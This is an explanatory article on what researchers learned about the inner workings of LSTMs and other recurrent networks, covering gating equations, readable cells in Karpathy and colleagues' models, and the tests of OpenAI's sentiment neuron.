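# Recurrent networks and LSTMs: what was learned about their inner workings before transformers replaced them

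## How an LSTM works and what it means to understand one

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a fixed-size internal state from each step to the next. The sequence may be speech, music or pen strokes; in text, each step is usually one word or one character. The best-known kind is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997). By the mid-2010s, LSTMs were a standard tool for speech recognition, translation and language modelling (predicting the next word or character of a text). Transformers, which work on a different principle, replaced them for text in about 2018.

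The designers of an LSTM specify only the form of the calculation. Training then adjusts the numbers in it, called weights, to improve the predictions. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained one set of LSTMs on Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and another on the source code of the Linux kernel. The formulas were the same in both cases, so the models of the novel differed from the models of the code only in their weights, of which a single-layer network had up to about 1.3 million. Anyone can print the weights, but they have no labels, so finding out what a trained network does with them takes further research. To judge how far that research got with LSTMs, we need to know how an LSTM computes and what would count as understanding it.

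### The recurrent network and the vanishing gradient

At step t a recurrent network takes the current input xₜ, a list of numbers that stands for the current character, and the state hₜ₋₁ that it computed one step earlier. It combines them into a new state. In the simplest version the rule is

```
hₜ = tanh(W·xₜ + R·hₜ₋₁ + b)
```

where W and R are tables of weights, b is a list of constant offsets called biases, and tanh squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The same weights serve at every step. A final layer turns hₜ into a probability for each possible next character. Each coordinate of the state is a unit (papers also write "neuron" or "cell"), and its value at a given moment is its activation. Whatever the network can use from earlier in the text has to pass through this one list of numbers.

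Training runs the network over a stretch of text, measures the error of its predictions and computes the gradient, which is how much the error would change if each weight moved a little. In a recurrent network this calculation goes backwards through the steps, as if the network were a very deep stack with one layer per character. In *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) wrote out how each step back multiplies the error signal by another factor, made up of the recurrent weights and the slope of the squashing function. Over a hundred steps, the signal is multiplied by about 0.00003 if each factor is 0.9, and by about 14,000 if each is 1.1.

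Pascanu and colleagues dealt with the second case, the exploding gradient, simply by shrinking the gradient whenever its length passed a threshold. The vanishing gradient is harder to fix, because it carries almost no information about how an early character affects a much later prediction. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had already shown how difficult it is to avoid. The logistic function, a common squashing function at the time, never has a slope above 0.25, so the gradient tends to vanish as long as the weights stay below 4 in size. Larger weights don't help, because they push the function towards its flat ends, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows.

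### The LSTM update

Their remedy starts with a linear unit connected to itself with a fixed weight of 1.0, which makes the factor exactly 1. The unit keeps its value from step to step, and an error signal passes back through it unchanged. Such a unit is hard to train on its own, because the same incoming weight would have to let one input in and keep hundreds of later ones out, and the same outgoing weight would have to pass the stored value on at the right moment and block it at all others. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore added gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step and multiplies by the signal passing through. The 1997 design had an input gate and an output gate. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, added the forget gate, because on a continuous stream with no marked ends the stored values could grow indefinitely until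 the network broke down.

With all three gates in place, one step of an LSTM looks like this:

```
i  = σ(W₁·xₜ + R₁·hₜ₋₁ + b₁)        input gate
f  = σ(W₂·xₜ + R₂·hₜ₋₁ + b₂)        forget gate
o  = σ(W₃·xₜ + R₃·hₜ₋₁ + b₃)        output gate
g  = tanh(W₄·xₜ + R₄·hₜ₋₁ + b₄)     candidate
cₜ = f · cₜ₋₁ + i · g               cell state
hₜ = o · tanh(cₜ)                   hidden state
```

The symbol σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. All the quantities on the left are lists with one entry per unit, and the multiplications in the last two lines go entry by entry. The cell state c is the network's memory. The hidden state h is the part of that memory that is passed to the rest of the network, including the gates at the next step. The most important line is the fifth, which updates the memory by adding the old memory, scaled by the forget gate, to new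 material, scaled by the input gate.

That plus sign eased the vanishing gradient problem. As Karpathy and colleagues explain, addition passes the error signal back unchanged, so the only factor left on the direct path from cₜ to cₜ₋₁ is f. With a forget gate of 0.999, about 90 per cent of the signal survives a hundred steps, but with a gate of 0.9 the fraction falls to 0.00003. The advantage is that the network can learn this factor and vary it between units and over time. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's networks bridged gaps of more than 1,000 steps on artificial tasks.

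Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared the standard LSTM with eight modifications in 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. None was significantly better, and the forget gate and the squashing of the output mattered most. (Their standard form also has "peephole" connections, direct links from the cell state to the gates, which the equations above leave out.) The one variant that comes up often is the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which merges the input and forget gates and keeps one state instead of two.

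### One cell, followed by hand

Suppose one cell is to record whether the text is currently inside quotation marks. Plain text often has the same mark for opening and closing, so the cell has to flip whenever a mark arrives and hold its value otherwise. Karpathy and colleagues call it a "simple exercise" to write down weights for such a cell. One solution lets c stand near +1 inside a quotation and near −1 outside. Let q be 1 if the current character is a quotation mark and 0 if it is anything else, and set

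```
i = σ(12q − 6)     f = σ(6 − 12q)     o = σ(6)     g = tanh(−4·hₜ₋₁)
```

On an ordinary character the forget gate is almost fully open and the input gate almost shut, so the old value stays. On a quotation mark the two swap: the old value goes and the candidate g comes in. Because of the −4, the candidate always has the opposite sign to the previous hidden value, and that produces the flip. Starting outside a quotation with c = −1, the six characters a"we"b give these values (the output gate stays at 0.998 throughout):

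| Character | i | f | g | c | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.002 | 0.998 | +0.995 | −0.995 | −0.76 |
| " | 0.998 | 0.002 | +0.995 | +0.990 | +0.76 |
| w | 0.002 | 0.998 | −0.995 | +0.986 | +0.75 |
| e | 0.002 | 0.998 | −0.995 | +0.981 | +0.75 |
| " | 0.998 | 0.002 | −0.995 | −0.990 | −0.76 |
| b | 0.002 | 0.998 | +0.995 | −0.985 | −0.75 |

The memory c decays slightly because the gates never quite reach 0 and 1. It falls by about 0.005 with each ordinary character, and would be down to half after about 115 characters inside a quotation. Using 10 and 20 in place of 6 and 12 cuts the loss to about 0.0001 per character. Training does push gates towards such extremes. Karpathy and colleagues found cells whose forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time.

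Training does not produce cells as isolated as the toy cell, which receives only one input and its own previous value. In a one-layer LSTM with 512 units, the three gates and the candidate of each unit each take in the hidden values of all 512 units, so 2,048 recurrent weights lead into one cell.

### What a transformer does differently

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which uses attention instead of a state carried from step to step. To predict the next word, the network computes a query at the current position, compares it with a key at each position so far, converts the matches into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values at those positions. A word 500 places back is therefore one step away, whereas in an LSTM information about it has to persist through 500 updates. Transformers also train much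 faster on parallel hardware because they process all positions of a training text at once, while an LSTM cannot compute hₜ before hₜ₋₁. The paper's larger model trained in 3.5 days on eight graphics processors and beat the best earlier English-to-German results by more than two points on BLEU, a standard score for translations. However, the computation required for attention grows with the square of the text's length, because every position has to be compared with every other (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026).

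Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. The layers of most newer recurrent language models, such as Mamba and RWKV, do the same. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested Mamba and RWKV with tools made for transformers in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* Mamba is a state-space model, which means that its state update is linear in the previous state, so training can run in parallel. A hybrid model mixes recurrent layers with attention layers.

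### Five levels of understanding

A complete list of weights is a complete description of a network. But in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observed that nobody who has such a list feels they understand how the network tells a cat from a dog. They thought a compact description was missing. Tic-tac-toe, for example, allows 255,168 different games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short list of rules for Go, and Lillicrap and Kording expected networks with broad human-like abilities to be even harder to compress. There is also no agreed test for when a description is good enough. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

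Understanding is thus a matter of degree. A five-level scale makes it possible to compare studies that would otherwise all be described with the same word, "understood".

1. A unit's activity matches a property of the text. Karpathy and colleagues found a cell in a trained LSTM that stays on between quotation marks, in one case for about 230 characters.
2. The property can be decoded from the state. From 2016 on, researchers trained probes, small classifiers that take a network's activations as input, and recovered linguistic information from the hidden states of LSTMs.
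3. Changing the unit changes the behaviour. Switch off the right unit in a language LSTM, and it makes more mistakes in matching a verb to a distant subject.
4. Someone has traced the weights that write and read the unit, which gives a circuit. In a 432-parameter recurrent network from ARC's *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny trained networks published by the Alignment Research Center, the weights of two units show that between them they hold the largest number read so far.
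5. The description covers the whole network well enough to predict its outputs. For a network with ten parameters that compares two numbers, ARC worked out from the weights that it errs about once in 13,000 tries, very close to the measured rate.

Levels 1 and 2 both rely on observation. A probe can detect more than a person can by eye, including a property spread over hundreds of units, but it still only observes the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives two reasons why an accurate probe proves little about the network: the probe may be detecting something correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech, and the later layers may never use the information. The toy cell illustrates the second reason. If we zero the weights from its hidden value to the output layer and to every other unit, the cell still tracks quotation marks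 perfectly and a probe can still read them off, but the predictions no longer depend on the cell.

Published work often blurs this distinction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts methods into three rungs by the causal evidence they can give. Probes are on the lowest rung, and patching, which copies an internal value from one run of a network into another, is on the middle one. The paper's scoring scheme treats "the model encodes X" as an overclaim of two rungs when it is inferred from an accurate probe.

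Level 3 requires an intervention, which means setting an internal value by hand and observing what happens to the output. The most common kind is ablation, or switching a part off. In the toy cell, one could set c to −1 between the w and the e. The closing mark would then switch the cell to "inside", and everything after it would come out inverted. This would show that the cell matters, but not how it gets its value.

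Answering that requires looking at the weights. A circuit is a set of units and the weights between them that together carry out an identified behaviour. Circuit-level understanding means an account that follows the weights from input to output and survives causal tests. For the toy cell, the level 4 account is short: +12 from the quotation mark to the input gate, −12 to the forget gate, −4 from the cell's own hidden value to the candidate, and whatever weights lead from there to the output. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, note that a strict end-to-end definition would also exclude most early work on transformers. That includes the work on induction heads, attention components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it, because they explain only part of the path from input to output.

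Knowing that a network performs a task perfectly does not tell us how it does so. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 30 gated recurrent networks trained on running parity, which means reporting whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. This is the toy cell's task with 1s in place of quotation marks. All 30 networks were 100 per cent accurate. The researchers then searched each network for the smallest set of units that carried the answer, by replacing a set's activations with those from a different sequence and checking whether the output followed the replacement more than 90 per cent of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. A single hand-written cell can do the task, but none of the trained networks used that solution.

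Reaching level 5 does not always require reaching level 4 first. A common way to describe a whole recurrent network is to find its fixed points, which are states that the update leaves unchanged, and map how other states move around them. This can be done without tracing individual weights. Even so, *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) lists a full understanding of recurrent dynamics as an open problem. Our understanding of a single network can also be at several levels at once. ARC had a working account of five of the sixteen units in the 432-parameter network. Most of the other eleven had denser connections, and nobody at ARC could yet derive the network's 95.3 per cent accuracy from its weights as efficiently as they could measure it by running examples.

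## Reading single cells by eye

The toy cell shows that an LSTM can keep track of quotation marks, but not that training will produce such a cell. In 2015 there was reason to doubt that it would, because training moves the weights in small steps along an approximate gradient and could easily miss a neat solution. Karpathy and colleagues knew of no one who had found such a cell in a network trained on real text, so they looked for one.

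They chose two contrasting texts: *War and Peace*, which has 3.26 million characters and is almost entirely plain English, and the Linux kernel source, which has 6.2 million and is full of brackets, comments and indentation. On each text they trained LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks with one to three layers to predict the next character. For the best LSTMs, they printed passages with each character coloured by tanh(c), the squashed value of one memory cell at that point, on a scale from red at −1 to blue at +1. Readers could then try to guess from the colours what the cell responded to.

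### What the cells followed

Several cells matched recognisable features of the text. One started high at the beginning of each line and decayed a little with every character until the next line break, so its value gave the position in the line. Another was on inside quotations. In the kernel source, some cells responded to strings and comments, to the parentheses after an "if", or to indentation. The response to indentation grew stronger as the code became more deeply indented.

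Training could not have directly taught the quotation cell to stay on for as long as 230 characters. Karpathy and colleagues unrolled the network for 100 steps, so the error signal from a bad prediction travelled back at most 100 characters. They suggested that the cell learned to track shorter quotations and then generalized to longer ones. This is plausible because the toy cell's rule (hold the value until the next mark) does not depend on length. It also fits what they saw early in training, when the LSTM's predictions most resembled those of a network that sees one previous character, then two, three and four.

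Hermans and Schrauwen (2013) had already found a similar result in networks without gates. In *Training and Analyzing Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, they trained plain recurrent networks of up to five layers on Wikipedia, in sequences of 250 characters. When one network read a passage with 296 characters between parentheses, its top layer raised the score of the closing parenthesis throughout and lowered it as soon as the parenthesis closed. They concluded that the network had learned something like a stable state, which it stays in until some input pushes it out.

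Hermans and Schrauwen also recorded where this memory failed. The network usually forgot an open parenthesis at the first full stop, ignored one that began a sentence, and could not handle nested parentheses. They had the networks continue 2,000 phrases that ended in an opening bracket. The best five-layer network failed to close the bracket in 12 per cent of cases and the one-layer network in 28 per cent. Karpathy and colleagues gave no such failure rates for their cells, which matters because a cell can track quotations perfectly in one long passage and still miss a whole class of them.

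The 2013 study also included an intervention on whole layers. Hermans and Schrauwen took a network whose five layers all fed the output directly, set one layer's contribution to zero, and had the network generate text. Without the bottom layer it soon produced long strings of rare characters, and without the top layer it produced word-length strings of letters that contained plausible syllables. Hermans and Schrauwen cautioned that the layers probably do not contribute independently. The result is level 3 evidence about blocks of 706 units and does not show what any single unit does.

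### Gates that stay open

Colouring text by a cell's value shows what the cell tracks. To see how cells hold their values, Karpathy and colleagues ran the networks on test text and recorded how often each gate was nearly shut (below 0.1, "left-saturated") or nearly open (above 0.9, "right-saturated"). They called cells whose forget gates were almost always open nearly perfect integrators, because these cells add new material to an almost undiminished old value. No cell had a forget gate that was almost always shut, which would have left it with no memory. The output gates all varied, so no cell was always visible to the rest of the network or always hidden from it.

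However, 0.9 is a low bar for long memory. Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, give a formula for how fast a cell forgets when nothing new comes in. Its value shrinks to about 37 per cent every T steps, where

```
T = −1 / ln(f)
```

and f is the forget gate. A gate of 0.9 gives a T of 9.5 characters, less than two English words. A gate of 0.99 gives about 100 characters and 0.999 about 1,000. To keep half its value over the 230 characters of the long quotation without being refreshed, a cell would need a gate of about 0.997. The saturation plots put all these cells in the same category.

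Chien, Zhang and Honey measured memory more directly in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020). They gave a network the same passage after two different openings and measured how long each unit's activity continued to differ. In the top layer of a character-level LSTM, the difference halved within 3 characters for over 63 per cent of units. It lasted beyond 10 characters for fewer than 15 per cent, and the slowest unit took 50. The method probably undercounts quotation cells, which would differ only if one of the openings left a quotation unclosed. Even so, units that hold a value for hundreds of characters seem to be rare.

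In the upper layers, most gates worked almost like switches, with values near 0 or near 1, but in the first layer they stayed in between. Karpathy and colleagues found this in all their models and wrote that they "struggle to explain this finding". The first layer of their three-layer GRU hardly used its previous state, as if it only processed the current character and passed the result up. Chien and colleagues later found that lower layers of LSTMs lose earlier context sooner than higher ones, which is consistent with this pattern but does not explain it. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) repeated the plots on a small GRU. Some of the GRU's cells acted as memory much of the time, but the paper describes findings of this kind as "not easy to interpret". Gate statistics show how long a cell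 could keep information, but not what information it keeps, so on their own they do not even reach level 1.

### Evidence from the predictions

Karpathy and colleagues compared their networks with n-gram models to check whether the networks' predictions drew on distant text. An n-gram model predicts the next character from counts of what followed the same n characters in the training text, so it cannot use anything further back. They scored each model by its cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the character that came next, where a lower score is better.

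| Best model of each kind | *War and Peace* | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 20-gram | 1.195 | 0.889 |
| Plain recurrent network | 1.239 | 1.116 |
| LSTM | 1.082 | 0.840 |
| GRU | 1.077 | 0.829 |

The paper compares the 20-gram's loss of 1.195 with 1.077 for its "best recurrent network". According to its table, that network was a three-layer GRU, whereas the coloured cells came from LSTMs. The best LSTM was only 0.005 behind the GRU, so it also beat the 20-gram. Both networks gave the right character a probability of about 34 per cent on (geometric) average, compared with 30 per cent for the 20-gram. The plain recurrent networks, which the researchers did not train at the largest size, lost to the 20-gram on both texts.

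On *War and Peace* the n-gram models stopped improving at about seven characters, so the recurrent networks may have won by using text from further back. But Karpathy and colleagues called this only "weak evidence" that the networks used information from more than 20 characters back, because the n-gram models relied on a smoothing method designed for words. Predictions of individual characters provided better evidence. The novel had a line break about every 70 characters, and the LSTM was clearly better than the 20-gram model at predicting them. It was also better at predicting closing braces in the kernel source. Its advantage on braces grew with the distance to the opening brace up to about 60 characters and then levelled off, which suggests that it had trouble keeping track of longer blocks.

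So the LSTM does use distant text, but evidence about the whole network does not show which cells carry the information. Karpathy and colleagues noted that the line-length cell seemed well tuned for predicting line breaks. This is a reasonable guess because the cell's behavior resembles the task, but dozens of other cells could be responsible for the predictions. They did not freeze or switch off any cell to test this, so all their readable cells stay at level 1.

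They also examined the network's errors. The best LSTM gave the correct character a probability below one half for 42 per cent of the *War and Peace* test text. If it mispredicted a name such as "Mary" the first time, it almost always made nearly the same errors when the name appeared again a few words later. In principle it could have stored the name and reused it, but it had not learned to. Increasing the network's size helped mainly with short-range patterns. The best LSTM had 26 times as many weights as the best of the smallest ones and made about 44,000 fewer errors. An n-gram model using nine characters or fewer could also have avoided about 36,000 of those 44,000 errors.

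### How many cells are readable

The 2015 paper shows a handful of cells and does not say how many the researchers examined to find them. Karpathy estimated that year that about 5 per cent of cells had learned something interesting and interpretable, while a large portion did nothing he could interpret. He did not explain how he had counted. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, reported a higher share, about 40 of the 256 units in a character-level LSTM, or 16 per cent. For each unit, they listed the five places in the training text where it was most active and judged by eye whether these had something in common. This is a loose standard, because a unit can meet it and still behave quite differently everywhere else.

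Neither number is a repeatable measurement. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, calls visualisation subjective and too laborious to apply to a whole network. It adds that people have difficulty interpreting by eye a unit that plays different roles in different contexts, and that they miss groups of units that only mean something together. An unreadable cell, as most are, may therefore be idle, or it may be part of a pattern that nobody can see by looking at cells one at a time.

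*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presents an interactive tool that can pick out such groups. The user selects a few words, for example "a little prince", and sets a threshold. The tool finds the units that stay above the threshold throughout the selection and, if the user wishes, are below it just before and after. It then searches a large body of text for other stretches where the same units are on, and lists the 50 best matches next to annotations such as parts of speech. A user who suspects that these units mark noun phrases can check whether most of the matches are noun phrases.

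In a two-layer LSTM trained on newspaper text, selecting a noun phrase brought up almost only noun phrases, and selecting the start of a verb phrase brought up mainly verb phrases. Searching is a better check than colouring a chosen passage because it can return counterexamples, although the user sees only the closest matches. Strobelt and colleagues wrote that the tool "cannot confirm or deny" a hypothesis and is meant to provide clues. They followed up the noun and verb phrase pattern outside the tool by identifying which units were on for every such phrase in an annotated collection. The two kinds of phrase largely separated, which comes close to level 2.

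They also found that single units were rarely meaningful in text, apart from those for quotation marks, brackets and commas. In an LSTM trained on the chords of rock and pop songs, by contrast, some single units switched on at the start of a standard progression and stayed on until it resolved. A single cell seems easiest to read when the data contain a rigid, recurring structure with a clear beginning and end. The line lengths, comments and quotations studied in 2015 all have this kind of structure, unlike most of grammar.

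### A cell for the ends of words

The most interesting unit that Kementchedjhieva and Lopez found was a partial exception. It often peaked at the end of a word, but it also peaked after "it" in "its" and after "according" in "accordingly". It responded to boundaries between morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words.

They considered whether the unit was predicting a space or signalling that a familiar string had just ended. If it were predicting a space, its activity should have peaked after a closing bracket, which a space usually follows, but it didn't. Over the whole training text, the correlation between the unit's activity and the predicted probability of a space was only 0.08. Both results favour the second explanation. Few studies of single cells at the time tested competing explanations against each other.

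In a separate experiment that pointed the same way, Kementchedjhieva and Lopez trained a second network to divide words into morphemes using all 256 units of the LSTM's hidden state. On a combined measure of precision and recall, it scored 69 out of 100 for boundaries where a word could also have ended, as in "drink+ing", but only 28 for boundaries such as "dis+like". It even split "antenna" into "ant" and "enna". The LSTM had apparently learned about morphemes mostly from words that appear inside other words. This is level 2 evidence about the hidden state as a whole. It does not show that the boundary unit supplied the information, and the researchers did not test this by switching the unit off.

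They also doubted that other networks would contain the same unit. They called themselves "lucky" to have found a network with such readable behaviour, and cited work in which changing only the random starting weights made an otherwise identical model process text very differently.

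## The sentiment neuron and the attempts to test it

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) described a recurrent network in which a single readable unit tracked whether a product review was favourable or unfavourable, a far less mechanical property than brackets or line lengths. This unit, which became known as the sentiment neuron, did reappear when researchers retrained the network.

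### How the unit came to light

Radford and colleagues, who worked at the AI company OpenAI, wanted to know whether a network trained only to predict text would also learn something useful for judging sentiment. They used a multiplicative LSTM with one layer of 4,096 units. This variant first mixes the current input with the previous hidden state,

```
m = (A·xₜ) · (B·hₜ₋₁)
```

where A and B are tables of weights and the two resulting lists are multiplied entry by entry. It then uses m in place of hₜ₋₁ in the equations for the gates and the candidate. The effect of the old state on the new one can therefore be different for every input character. In trial runs this version learned faster than an ordinary LSTM.

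The model was trained to predict the next byte (one character in plain English text) in 82 million Amazon reviews, which totaled about 38 billion bytes. Training used no sentiment labels. It took a month on four graphics processors, according to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017).

After training the network without labels, Radford and colleagues ran it over labelled reviews, took the cell state after the last character as a list of 4,096 numbers, and trained a linear probe to predict the label from that list. They used an L1 penalty, which adds a term to the probe's training loss proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, so inputs that contribute little end up with a weight of zero. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews, the probe scored 91.8 per cent, compared with 90.2 for the previous best, an ensemble of 30 models. It used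 surprisingly few of the units, and one stood out when the researchers examined them.

The unit's final values on IMDB film reviews formed two separate humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for all 4,096 units together. Radford and colleagues took the small gap to suggest that the unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the network retained.

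As the network read, words such as "best" and "horrendous" changed the unit's value sharply, and the value also changed a lot at the ends of phrases and sentences. In a sentence about something that "got lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion. So far, the evidence is of the same kind as for the quotation cell of 2015, with the important addition of accuracy measured over a whole test set.

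### Overwriting the unit

Radford and colleagues also had the network write reviews while they held the unit's hidden value at +1 or −1 throughout. Nobody had done this with the 2015 cells. At +1 the network produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced "A waste of time and money." This is an intervention on a running language model, so it is evidence at level 3.

This evidence is thin, however. The paper prints five samples for each setting and gives no count of how often the sentiment came out as intended. It doesn't compare them with samples in which the unit was left alone or another unit was held at the same value. The training data contained more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews, so the network would probably have written many favourable reviews anyway. The negative samples are therefore more informative, but they match the intended sentiment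 less well, and one opens with "Great little item." The chosen values are also extreme, since a hidden value can approach +1 or −1 but never reach them. A large effect at these extremes doesn't establish how much the unit contributes at the values it normally takes.

Two years later, in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) gave language models 1,000 real reviews as starting texts and had each model write 20 new reviews from each. A separate classifier, about 96 per cent accurate on real reviews, judged whether each new review had the same sentiment as the original. On Amazon reviews, a multiplicative LSTM kept the sentiment in 63.2 per cent of cases, and fixing the sentiment neuron to the desired sign raised this to 70.7 per cent. On Yelp reviews, the rate was 71.0 per cent without this change and 70.1 per cent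 with it.

The unit had a detectable effect on only one of the two datasets. Even there, nearly three in ten reviews had the wrong sentiment, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of the unit as "a direct dial". The comparison also has weaknesses. The starting text already pushed the model towards the right sentiment, and the LSTM tended to drift off topic, in one case from a shirt to a restaurant. Adelani and colleagues were comparing attacks on review sites, so they had no reason to include a control in which they fixed a random unit.

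### Taking the unit away from the classifier

Donnelly and Roegiest made the most direct challenge in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019). They first retrained the network from scratch, and a strongly predictive unit appeared again, with the opposite sign. A reproduction by Nvidia had also produced a unit of opposite sign. The sign does not matter, because flipping it for one unit and for all the weights applied to that unit's output leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Radford and colleagues had also trained a second model, whose best single unit scored 92.42 per cent on IMDB, according to the 2018 version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. The unit was therefore not an accident of one training run, although all these networks had nearly the same design and were trained on the same kind of text.

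Donnelly and Roegiest then went back to the original network, whose weights OpenAI had released, and trained new classifiers on it. Some could use every unit, some every unit except the sentiment neuron, and some only the sentiment neuron. The table gives their accuracy in per cent on SST, on two other sets of short reviews (MR for films and CR for products) and on IMDB.

| Input to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
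|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment neuron hardly changed accuracy. On SST, about two more sentences were classified correctly, a gain too small to show that the unit does harm. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 units each, and most were more accurate than the sentiment neuron alone. Having a hundred inputs instead of one gave these classifiers an advantage, but if the unit held nearly all the information about sentiment, the random sets, most of which left it out, should have done much worse.

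Radford and colleagues showed that one unit is nearly sufficient for a sentiment classifier, and Donnelly and Roegiest showed that it is not necessary. Both can be true if the network stores the same information many times over. The later result does show that one unit can perform nearly as well as all of them even when the other units contain plenty of information about sentiment.

Neither result shows whether the language model relies on the unit. Donnelly and Roegiest removed it only from the values they passed to the classifier. It stayed active inside the network, where its value fed into the calculation of all the other units at every step. Those units may have carried sentiment because they received it from the sentiment neuron. Finding out would require holding the unit at a neutral value while the network reads, then checking whether the other units still track sentiment and whether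 the predictions of the next character get worse. Neither paper reports such a test. The overwriting experiment comes closer because it changed the running network, but it shows only that the unit can influence the output, not how much the network normally depends on it.

Donnelly and Roegiest also tested the classifier by adding one word to the end of each review. Adding "Wonderful" reduced the full classifier's accuracy on SST from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent, about what it would score by calling every sentence positive. Adding "Terrible" reduced it to 72.16 per cent. One added word barely affected accuracy on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten copies of "Wonderful" reduced it to 50.30 per cent. When the classifier received the average of the state over the whole text instead of the final state, its accuracy on SST stayed at about 89 per cent with either word.

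This is a serious flaw in a sentiment classifier, but it is only indirect evidence about the sentiment neuron, because the classifier in this test used all the units. It does fit Radford and colleagues' description of the unit as a running estimate of *local* sentiment. The final state seems to reflect mostly the sentiment of the most recent text, and it is reasonable to give a last word of strong praise heavy weight when predicting the next few characters.

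### Readable units and important units

Donnelly and Roegiest saw support for their doubts in Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. Morcos and colleagues measured how selective each unit of an image classifier was, with an index that compares its average activity for its favourite class, μ₁, with its average for all the other classes, μ₂:

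```
selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)
```

The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to everything and 1 for a unit that responds to only one class. The researchers then set units to zero one at a time and recorded how much the network's error grew. If the readable units were the important ones, removing units with a higher index should have increased the error more. The correlation between the index and the increase in error was 0.095 in a small network that recognised handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in a larger network for small colour photographs, so the more selective units there tended to matter less.

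They also found that networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks that had learned real ones. Among 200 networks trained on the same photographs with unshuffled labels, the five that did best on new images lost accuracy more slowly as units were removed than the five that did worst, so heavy reliance on a few units was a sign that a network would do worse on new images.

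It is unclear how far this applies to the sentiment neuron. Morcos and colleagues tested no recurrent networks or language models. They also noted that they had measured selectivity for the classes a network was trained to output, which might differ from selectivity for other features, and sentiment was not an output class of the review model. Their work is best taken as a warning that a unit can be easy to interpret without being important, so researchers have to measure its importance separately.

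In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) ranked the units of LSTMs trained for translation or language modelling in two ways. In the first, they trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech and ranked the units by the size of their weights in the probe. The second needed no labels. They trained three networks on different thirds of the data and ranked each unit by its strongest correlation with any unit in another network, reasoning that what several networks learn independently is likely to matter.

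Their results show that a probe's accuracy after units are removed depends heavily on whether it is retrained. With all units of the English language model, the probe for part of speech was 92.9 per cent accurate. With only the lowest-ranked tenth of the units, its accuracy fell to 18.4 per cent, but retraining it on those units raised this to 62.4 per cent. A new probe can use information that the old one did not use, and Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier every time.

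Dalvi and colleagues tested the running network by setting units to zero while it translated. Removing the top 50 of about 2,000 units in the label-free ranking lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, which ruins a translation, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by about half a point. Removing the units that the part-of-speech probe ranked highest did less damage than removing the top label-free units, but more than removing the bottom ones. The units that best revealed grammar therefore only partly overlapped with those that mattered for translation. Removing the top units also hurt the language model's predictions far more than removing the bottom ones. By the logic of the label-free ranking, the sentiment neuron is a good candidate for an important unit because it kept reappearing, but Dalvi and colleagues did not study the review model.

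They also found that some properties are spread across more units than others. A couple of units carried most of the information about the names of months, whereas nouns and verbs took several dozen. Sentiment in the review model is hard to classify as either concentrated or spread out, because one unit is nearly enough but many others can replace it.

### The weights behind the unit

The researchers who retrained, overwrote or removed the sentiment neuron did not trace the weights that write to it, and no later work appears to have done so. Work on the neuron never went beyond level 3. The released network has 86,245,112 parameters, according to Wolfram's *Sentiment Language Model Trained on Amazon Product Review Data*. About 16,000 recurrent weights lead from the mixed list m into the unit's gates and candidate, and each entry of m depends on all 4,096 hidden values and on the current character.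 An account of the unit would have to explain how the letters of "horrendous" add up to a large negative step, how a preceding "not" reverses it, and how the result changes the odds of the next character.

Radford and colleagues offered two guesses about why the unit exists. One is that sentiment helps predict the rest of a review. The other is that LSTM gates act on each entry separately, so training may favour storing a feature in a single entry. They called the matter an open question, and OpenAI described the phenomenon as "more mysterious than clear".

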